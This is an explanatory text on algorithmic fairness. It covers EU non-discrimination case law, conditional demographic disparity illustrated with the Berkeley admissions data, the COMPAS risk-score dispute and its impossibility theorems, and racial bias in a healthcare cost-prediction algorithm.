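The other side then offers its justification. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, explain that the aim must be important enough to warrant the harm. A metric can't judge whether it is, but it can show whether another model would predict equally well with a smaller gap between groups. But Weerts and colleagues point out that if past discrimination shaped the records, a model that is accurate on them may still be bad at finding good employees.

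Sometimes a less harmful rule can be found by reading the eligibility conditions, without measuring outcomes. The Dutch tax administration used a fraud-risk model for childcare benefits that counted Dutch citizenship as a factor, so non-citizens faced more scrutiny. The Dutch data protection authority analysed this as indirect discrimination. It noted that citizenship alone doesn't decide who is eligible, and that the administration could have asked about citizenship and lawful residence together.

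### No fixed threshold

The Court usually describes how large a disadvantage must be with phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", but Wachter and colleagues also found some numbers.

| Case | Figure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Rinner-Kühn* | 89% of those affected were women | Enough to infer discrimination |
| *Schönheit and Becker* | 87.9% of part-timers were women | Enough for a presumption |
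| *Gerster* | 87% of part-timers were women | Enough for a presumption |
| *Moreno* | 80% of those affected were women | Enough for a presumption |
| *Nolte* | 60% of those affected were women | Probably "quite insufficient", in the view of the Court's adviser |
| *Seymour-Smith* | 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met the rule | Apparently too small a gap |

The rows of this table don't all measure the same thing, so they don't establish a threshold of about 80%. The first five give women's share of the people whom a rule burdens, while the last gives each sex's chance of meeting the rule. If 87% of part-timers are women, a rule against part-timers might affect most women in the workforce or very few of them.

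In *Seymour-Smith* the Court said "the best approach" was to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the Court's "gold standard" and show that the Court has often ignored it. In *Seymour-Smith*, the proportion of women who met the requirement was 0.89 of the proportion of men, which would also have passed the four-fifths rule, although women were nearly 1.4 times as likely to fail to meet it.

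The choice of figures can decide a case. In *Bilka*, the pension case that introduced indirect discrimination, the company argued that 81.3% of its pensions went to women, who made up 72% of its workforce. By those figures, women did better than demographic parity requires, but the Court looked instead at who worked part-time.

Context can also matter more than the numbers. A smaller gap may be enough to show disadvantage if it has persisted for years. In *Schnorbus*, the Court needed no statistics to see that a preference for job applicants who had done compulsory military service put women at a disadvantage, because Germany conscripted only men. In *YS v NK*, a cut to very large pensions affected more men than women. The Court's adviser saw no particular disadvantage to men, who held most of the large pensions because they had earned more. She would presumably have taken the same gap more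 seriously if it had affected more women, because it would have added to an existing inequality.

### The case against automating fairness

Because judges settle these steps case by case, Wachter and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate a judgement of discrimination in Europe. A developer who hard-codes particular groups and a threshold into software makes the judges' choices for everyone it assesses, without a court's authority.

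Wachter and colleagues also think that courts can't keep relying on common sense and should use statistics more. Judges have relied on common sense because it was obvious whom a rule would disadvantage. Everybody knew, for example, that women did most part-time work, so a rule that disadvantaged part-time workers would mostly affect women. But an algorithm may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that match no familiar prejudice, and a person who never sees a job advertisement doesn't know that there is anything to complain about.

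They reject a test that many judgments have used implicitly, which is whether the protected group makes up most of the people a rule burdens. The test works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but it gives minorities less protection because they are minorities. For example, a company with 100 white and 10 black employees could withdraw a benefit from all 10 black employees and still pass the test by also withdrawing it from 10 white employees, even though the other 90 would keep it.

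### Conditional demographic disparity

Their alternative compares two shares. For women applying to a university, let

$$D = \frac{\text{women rejected}}{\text{everyone rejected}}, \qquad A = \frac{\text{women admitted}}{\text{everyone admitted}}.$$

There is demographic disparity against women if $D > A$, which happens exactly when their admission rate is lower than men's. Conditional demographic disparity makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute $r$, such as the department they applied to, and asks whether $D_r > A_r$. To get one summary for the university, we average the departments' shares, weighting each department by its share of applicants:

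$$\bar{D} = \sum_r \frac{n_r}{n} D_r, \qquad \bar{A} = \sum_r \frac{n_r}{n} A_r.$$

Wachter and colleagues apply this to a famous table of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers six departments, whose names the university removed.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of admitted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 15% | 6% |
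| B | 313 of 520 (60%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 5% | 4% |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 63% | 66% |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 49% | 47% |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 64% | 68% |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 52% | 47% |
| All six | 1,158 of 2,651 (44%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 32% | 46% |

Overall, women are 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected, a clear disparity. When the figures are conditioned on department, women are 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight advantage. The reversal happens because about half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

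Under the strict version of the definition, $D_r > A_r$ for any choice of attributes counts as a disparity. Wachter and colleagues advise against searching every subgroup for one, because with enough subgroups chance alone will produce a few disparities. Averaging across subgroups can hide real disparities, because a department that favours women can cancel out one that doesn't. Wachter and colleagues would test department E separately if there were a prior reason to suspect it.

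The size of the difference between $D$ and $A$ can also mislead. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority. If 10% of the minority and 50% of everyone else succeed, the minority makes up 0.4% of the successful applicants and 3.5% of the unsuccessful ones. The difference is about 3 percentage points, compared with 14 at Berkeley, even though the minority's success rate is only a fifth of the majority's. A judge would also need to see the selection rates.

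### What to condition on

The Berkeley calculation treats the choice of department as an acceptable reason for different admission rates, and perhaps it is. But if the university gave fewer places to subjects that women tended to choose, without good reason, the department figures would hide the practice that a court ought to examine.

*Bilka* shows how conditioning on a challenged criterion can hide the disparity it causes. Suppose, to simplify, that every full-time worker got a pension and no part-time worker did. Men and women with the same working hours were then treated identically, so the disparity disappears when we condition on hours. But the claimant was challenging the distinction by working hours itself. Conditioning on height would likewise hide the disparity caused by the height rule for police recruits.

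Conditioning on a factor means accepting it as a legitimate explanation, a decision that belongs to the justification step of the legal test. If a company can build its explanation into the first set of figures, the claimant may bear the burden of disproving it before the company has had to prove anything. It would be safer to report the unconditional gap first and let the company argue for each condition it wants to add.

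Wachter and colleagues say that courts will have to decide which conditions are reasonable. In a later paper they accept that developers may pick favourable conditions, but argue that if companies published their choice, affected people and regulators could at least see and dispute it. This depends on someone requiring companies to publish it.

### Preserving or transforming past bias

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) divides fairness metrics into two kinds. It opens with the algorithm that graded English school-leavers in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams. By design, the algorithm fitted pupils' grades to their school's past results, so a strong pupil at a historically weak school could lose out. This happened disproportionately to poorer and ethnic-minority pupils.

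They call a metric "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor, one that matches the recorded outcomes without error, always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. In the earlier example of an invented lender, 50% of group A and 32% of group B would repay, and a perfect predictor approves exactly those people. Its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. But its approval rates differ by 18 percentage points, so it fails demographic parity. Equalised odds is therefore bias preserving and demographic parity is bias transforming. They count 13 of 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, two of them only if the predictor can be perfect without using the protected characteristic.

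They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means correcting existing disadvantage as well as treating people alike. A metric that takes past decisions as its standard of correctness can preserve that disadvantage. They recommend bias-transforming metrics for actual decisions, and warn that a company may face a presumption of discrimination if it uses a metric based on past decisions where unjustified disparities already exist. This warning seems a little too strong, because a claimant has to show how a system affects people, and the choice of metric doesn't show that.

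Weerts and colleagues share the worry about the status quo, but their reading of the case law makes the recommendation harder to follow. A common way to reach demographic parity is to set a lower cutoff for one group, which resembles a quota. In *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, the Court accepted flexible quotas but not automatic ones, and EU law permits such measures without requiring them. Another way is to take benefits from the better-off group. In *Cresco*, where a law gave a religious holiday only to some workers, the Court held that the employer had to extend the benefit to the others rather than withdraw it. The easiest ways to satisfy a bias transforming metric can therefore be unlawful.

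Weerts and colleagues also doubt that the law has a single aim, because it redistributes opportunities, protects dignity and recognises past injustice, and in some settings it requires only equal treatment. Wachter and colleagues concede that EU law contains no clear general duty to prevent inequality in advance.

The label "bias" also causes problems. A perfect test for a disease that is more common among women will flag a higher proportion of women than men. It satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity, and nobody would want to equalise the diagnosis rates. Wachter and colleagues note a similar problem in lending, where enforcing parity could give loans to people who can't repay them and lead to more bankruptcies in a disadvantaged group.

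The classification has a further gap, because a metric classed as bias transforming can preserve existing inequality. Wachter and colleagues note that equalised odds is conditional parity with the recorded outcome as the condition, and they class it as bias preserving. They class conditional parity on any other attribute as bias transforming. But suppose an employer bases its pay offers on applicants' previous salaries. Men and women with the same previous salary get the same offer, which satisfies conditional parity, and the existing pay gap carries over intact. Weerts and colleagues think that relying on past salaries could be indirect discrimination. The classification is a useful reminder to check where the recorded outcomes came from, but a developer can't use it to determine which metric is lawful.

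### Metrics built from the law

Some researchers have tried to make fairness metrics reflect more of the law. In *AI Fairness Compliance*, Calegari measures contextual equality by choosing legally and socially relevant conditions, computing an existing metric within each subgroup those conditions define, and averaging the results. For systems that predict a score, Calegari applies 400 cutoffs to the score and reports the share of cutoffs at which the gap between groups stays within a tolerance.

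In one experiment, a model predicted the grades of Portuguese school pupils, with sex as the protected characteristic. Without any condition, 15% of the cutoffs counted as fair. Conditioning on weekly study time raised this to 51%, and conditioning on the mother's education lowered it to zero. Calegari reasonably takes this as evidence that fairness assessments need context, but it also shows that a company could get almost any result it wanted by choosing what to condition on.

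The percentages of "fair" cutoffs depend directly on the tolerance, which was 20 percentage points. Calegari says the exact value isn't important because legal experts will make the final assessment, but the procedure still needs a threshold, and the law doesn't supply one. A second experiment, on pupils in the Canary Islands, used socio-economic status as the protected characteristic. This is a sensible concern for a school system, but the EU directives don't cover it.

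Sargeant and Magnusson formalise British law instead. They divide the legal analysis into four questions: what the law prohibits, what it allows, how a decision-maker becomes liable, and what can excuse it. They argue that most fairness metrics address only part of the first question. They also separate real differences between people from errors in a model's estimates. Suppose that 80% of borrowers in each of two groups repay, but a model trained on few members of one group estimates their chance of repaying at 70%. The resulting gap in approvals comes from the model's error, so a lender can't defend it as a difference in risk.

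The proposed metric, "conditional estimation parity", focuses on errors in estimating applicants' true probabilities. This is closer to the legal question than comparing approval rates alone, but the true probabilities are theoretical and nobody can observe them. A court would still have to hear evidence about how close the estimates came and decide which differences between applicants were legitimate reasons for treating them differently.

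Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tested a bias-reducing algorithm on three standard datasets and found that it performed differently on each. They too conclude that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and its justification.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and classes hiring systems as high-risk. He and colleagues describe two sets of duties for the providers of these systems, who are generally the developers. Article 10 requires providers to examine training and test data for bias. Article 72 requires them to keep monitoring the system once it is on the market by actively collecting and analysing relevant data. He and colleagues count checks for discriminatory outputs as part of this monitoring, but the article does not specify which groups to compare, which metric to use or what gap to tolerate.

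The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies have been drafting. A system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. This presumption doesn't extend to the non-discrimination directives, so even a standard that specified a fairness metric and a threshold wouldn't settle an indirect-discrimination claim.

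Companies would still like a numerical threshold for fairness. When researchers worked with InfoJobs, a recruitment platform with more than 10 million candidates, its team wanted recommended thresholds that could trigger alerts. This is reasonable for a monitoring tool, provided that the company investigates alerts and doesn't treat their absence as a reason to stop investigating.

A more basic obstacle is that providers often lack the data to compute any metric. Comparing outcomes by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity, and the GDPR generally forbids processing such information. The Act makes an exception for detecting bias during development, but He and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover monitoring afterwards. Candidates' consent is a doubtful basis for an employer, because people who want a job may not feel free to refuse. He and colleagues propose that an independent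 third party ask candidates for the information after they learn the result of their application. The platform and the third party then compute the metrics jointly on encrypted data, so the employer never sees an individual's answers.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. It also proposed widening the permission to use sensitive data to detect bias. The non-discrimination directives already apply to hiring software, regardless of when the Act's duties begin.

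## Two definitions of a fair risk score in the COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute about fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Northpointe, which renamed itself Equivant in 2017, developed it. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, which covers employment, housing and drug use, among other topics, but not race. It scores the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

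In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that COMPAS treated black and white defendants alike. Both sides used the same records from Broward County, Florida, and each had figures that supported its case.

### The same defendants, counted two ways

Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores that Broward County had given defendants in 2013 and 2014, and then looked up who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* groups medium and high scores together as "higher risk". A "positive" here is a prediction of a new arrest, so a false positive is bad news for the defendant. (In the lending example a positive was an approved loan.)

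| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then compared their risk labels by race. Among those with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants had been labeled higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

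Northpointe judged COMPAS by its precision, also called positive predictive value, which is the share of people labeled higher-risk who are later arrested again. That share was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the label implied a similar likelihood of a new arrest for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Three other researchers defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that the scores are approximately calibrated by race and satisfy predictive parity at the cutoff in the table.

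In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica granted that the test might work well for its customers, mainly judges, but argued that it looks very different to a defendant wrongly labeled a future criminal.

The gap doesn't depend on the cutoff, which some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a higher-risk label among people with no new arrest were still 1.7 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6.

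When ProPublica had less than two years of records on someone, it mistakenly kept them in the data if they had a new arrest but dropped them if they didn't. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake lowers precision but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the racial gap that started the dispute remains.

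### Why the two sides couldn't both get their way

Chouldechova found a short identity that connects the two sets of figures. Take a group of $N$ people, of whom a share $p$ will have a new arrest. If the tool's false-negative rate is $\text{FNR}$ and its false-positive rate is $\text{FPR}$, the numbers of correct and incorrect flags are

$$TP = Np(1-\text{FNR}), \qquad FP = N(1-p)\,\text{FPR}.$$

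Precision is $\text{PPV} = TP/(TP+FP)$, which means that $FP/TP = (1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Substituting the two expressions and solving for the false-positive rate gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false-negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will have a new arrest and the tool flags 300 of them. For 60% of its flags to be right, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 who won't have a new arrest, so its false-positive rate is 40%.

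In the second group, the base rate is 30%, so 300 people will have a new arrest. The tool flags 300 people, and 180 of them will have a new arrest. The other 120 are false positives among the 700 people who will not, which makes a false-positive rate of about 17%. This rate is lower than the first group's because the second group has fewer false positives and more people who will not have a new arrest.

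We could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 17% and keep precision at 60%, but the tool would miss 74% of the people in that group who will be arrested again, up from 40%. Or we could give the second group the first group's error rates, as in the lending example, but its precision would drop to 39%. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ may be best in some cases, and shows that in the Broward data even small differences in precision allow a wide choice of error rates.

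*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores meant as probabilities. It used three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who will be arrested again is the same in both groups, and the average score among people who won't be is also the same in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

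The proof is short. In a group with base rate $p$, let $x$ be the average score of people who won't have a new arrest and $y$ the average score of people who will. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

$$(1-p)x + py = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

The other two conditions require the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when $y=1$ and $x=0$, which means perfect prediction. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a tool that almost meets all three must have almost equal base rates or almost perfect predictions. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

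Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is $p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$, where TPR is the true-positive rate. If both rates are equal across groups but the base rate $p$ isn't, the selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the tool does no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose two groups of applicants repay at rates of 33% and 10%. The bank's classifier satisfies both definitions by approving, in each group, 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. Bargh and his co-authors, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, recommend comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity.

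### What the theorems leave open

Because the groups had different base rates and COMPAS was roughly equally precise for each, its error rates were bound to be unequal in some way. The gap that ProPublica found therefore doesn't prove that Northpointe was careless or prejudiced, but COMPAS could still be unfair despite its roughly equal precision.

The conflict between these conditions makes fair prediction impossible only if fairness requires all of them. Some scholars have concluded that fair prediction is impossible, but their conclusion depends on that moral premise, which no theorem proves. Kleinberg and colleagues call each condition a natural notion of fairness and decline to recommend one.

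The theorems also don't determine the size of the gap between the two groups' false-positive rates. If the invented tool had a precision of 0.9 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, its false-positive rates would be 10% and about 4%, a difference of 6 percentage points instead of 23.

The harm also depends on what courts do with the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled higher-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the difference in their false-positive rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. With the Broward rates and a choice between release and 30 days in jail, black defendants with no new arrest would spend about six more days in jail on average than white defendants with no new arrest. If the label instead led to a place on a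 treatment programme, the same error rates would benefit black defendants more.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the conflicting conditions aren't requirements of fairness. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* describes a case in which each person receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor predicts heads if the number on the label is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

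| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False-positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False-negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Everything differs between the rooms except the base rate, yet it's hard to see how the predictor is unfair to anyone because of their room. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, the example violates all but calibration. This is awkward for both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because the violated criteria include Northpointe's predictive parity and ProPublica's equal error rates.

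The obvious objection is that race, unlike a room, shapes people's lives and has a history of oppression behind it. Hedden accepts this but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary for fairness. His reply works against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it doesn't settle whether fairness requires them for groups like black defendants. The gap between the rooms arose by chance, and another random draw could reverse it, whereas the racial gap in Broward County would probably reappear among next year's defendants.

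In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give a more practical reason to distrust group error rates. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk and detains everyone above 30%. Group A has 100 people at 10% risk and 100 at 50%, while group B has 150 at 10% and 50 at 50%. The court detains 50 of the 140 people in group A who wouldn't have reoffended (36%), and 25 of the 160 in group B (16%). Everyone faced the same standard, and the false-positive rates differ only because more people in group A are far above the cutoff. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination would show up in how the court treats people near the cutoff, but error rates also count everyone far from it.

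A false-positive rate can fall when a group's situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences that mostly involve black people. If this adds 100 people with a 10% risk to group A, the court releases them all, and the group's false-positive rate drops from 36% to 22%. The court still detains the same people, and another 100 now have an arrest on their record.

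Forcing the rates to match also has drawbacks. Using the Broward data on arrests for violent crime, Corbett-Davies and Goel start from a single cutoff of 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalise false-positive rates is to detain white defendants above 17% and black defendants above 31%. (They print these two numbers the other way round, but the rest of their argument requires this order.) The court would then jail some white defendants at a risk level it considers acceptable, and release more high-risk defendants into some black neighbourhoods, where most of the victims would live. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of the paper, argues that common fairness definitions typically produce policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning roughly that some other policy would do better on all of the decision-maker's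 goals.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone. This assumes that mistakes are equally harmful for everyone and that the estimates are good. Calibration can't guarantee good estimates. They describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, in a city where black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often. The scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas.

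The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a version of ProPublica's measure that uses the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate. Her *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness is usually about how to treat people. In Broward County, the ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants, for whom the tool leaned towards false alarms, and 0.5 for white defendants, for whom it leaned towards missed arrests.

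Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. It's debatable how strong a reason this is, since the ratios in the worked example above were 1.0 and 0.43 purely because the base rates differed. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, so the two views are closer than they first appear. On this view, error rates serve much the same purpose as the four-fifths ratio did for investigators.

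Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the algorithm more accurate, if necessary by letting it use race to determine which other facts are relevant. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. She argues that American law restricts this less than many developers assume.

### Arrests in place of offences

The discussion so far has treated a new arrest as a new offence. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody has a record of that. ProPublica counted new arrests, following Northpointe's own definition, including arrests for misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence.

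Many offences never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Some people counted as non-reoffenders in the Broward data had presumably reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, both sides' figures could be misleading.

Suppose 50 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 40 of the 50 in one group and only 20 in the other. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, because the recorded base rates are 40% and 20%, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The impossibility theorems would apply to the recorded arrests but not to the offences, because the true base rates are equal.

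The US Supreme Court raised this problem long before COMPAS. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, partly by arguing that police arrested more young men than young women for drunk driving. Hellman recalls Justice Brennan's reply that reckless young men become arrest statistics while young women are "chivalrously escorted home".

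A partial remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe depend less on where and whom the police patrol. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the groups differ even by this measure, with 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants in Broward County having a new arrest for a violent offence. They think the gap reflects a real difference caused by past discrimination, though they acknowledge that arrests only approximate offending. COMPAS also predicted violence poorly. According to ProPublica, only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

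### What the Wisconsin court required

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and mentioned his high COMPAS scores among the reasons. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe kept its method secret, so he couldn't check how it had produced his scores. The scores also relied on statistics about groups, and they took his sex into account.

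COMPAS may be calibrated by race, but the version that Broward County used was not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Wisconsin used separate scales for men and women, which corrects this. The state's supreme court approved in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that if including gender makes the tool more accurate, "it serves the interests of institutions and defendants". The EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view of insurance premiums, ruling that accurate statistics about men and women did not justify charging them differently.

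The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

The court also required any sentencing report that contains a score to include written warnings to the judge. These state that the method is a trade secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some researchers have asked whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. They also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers designed it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

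None of this sets a maximum gap in error rates or a minimum precision. That is appropriate for a decision about one person, since Loomis's sentence could be unjustified even if COMPAS satisfied every group metric. But a judge can't tell from the warnings how far to discount a score of 8, and a judge who has seen the score may find it easy to supply other reasons for the same sentence. Loomis had brought only a due process claim, so the court didn't rule on whether the tool violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and it didn't have to choose between ProPublica's definition of fairness and Northpointe's.

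## Health-care spending as a measure of health need

Hospitals can check how well spending stands in for health need, because they record both what a patient's care costs and how ill the patient is. Nobody could make a similar check on arrests and offences in the COMPAS dispute. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used records of both cost and illness to study a commercial algorithm that was used to identify the neediest patients by predicting who would cost the most.

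### How the algorithm chose patients

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get a place. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

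The algorithm in the study used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it sent their doctor background information and a request to consider enrolling them.

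Two assumptions connect this prediction to the programme's purpose. Health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest need for care. The developer then assumed that the patients with the greatest need are those who will cost the most. The first assumption could fail for a very ill patient whom better coordination wouldn't help, but the study is about the second.

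Obermeyer and colleagues had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They also had the commercial algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict, which outsiders rarely have access to. They could compare these with the patients' later diagnoses and laboratory results.

### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

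At the threshold for automatic identification, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

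Yet black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar health-care spending, which was what the algorithm predicted. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore roughly calibrated by race, as COMPAS was, and anyone who tested it only against spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

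A comparison of selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected white patients at about 0.63 times the rate of black patients. An investigator using the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the algorithm might be discriminating against white patients.

The explanation is that hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. To see why this skews the score, suppose that each condition costs $k_g$ a year to treat in group $g$, so that a patient with $H$ conditions costs $C = k_g H$. If the score $R$ is calibrated for cost, people with that score cost $R$ on average in both groups, which means that

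$$E[H \mid R, g] = \frac{R}{k_g}.$$

If spending were $2,000 per condition for white patients and $1,600 for black patients (invented figures), a predicted cost of $8,000 would correspond to four conditions in a white patient and five in a black patient. Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't close this gap. In this simple model, a score can be calibrated for both cost and illness only if spending per condition is the same in both groups.

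The averages for the whole sample hid the problem because care for black patients cost about 12% more overall. But they had 58% more active chronic conditions.

Everyone in the sample was insured, so a lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble with transport, time off work or child care, and that some black patients distrust the health system or get worse treatment from it. They cite a trial that randomly assigned black patients to black or white doctors, in which those with black doctors accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Spending in the hospital's records also fits poor access to routine care, with less spent on specialists and surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

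Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

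To measure the distortion, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker black patient just below it, and repeated this until the black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could adopt this procedure, because it selects patients by race and uses health information that becomes available only later.

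A more practical remedy is to change the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, and tested them on patients they had held back. The first model predicted total costs, the second predicted "avoidable" costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

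| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

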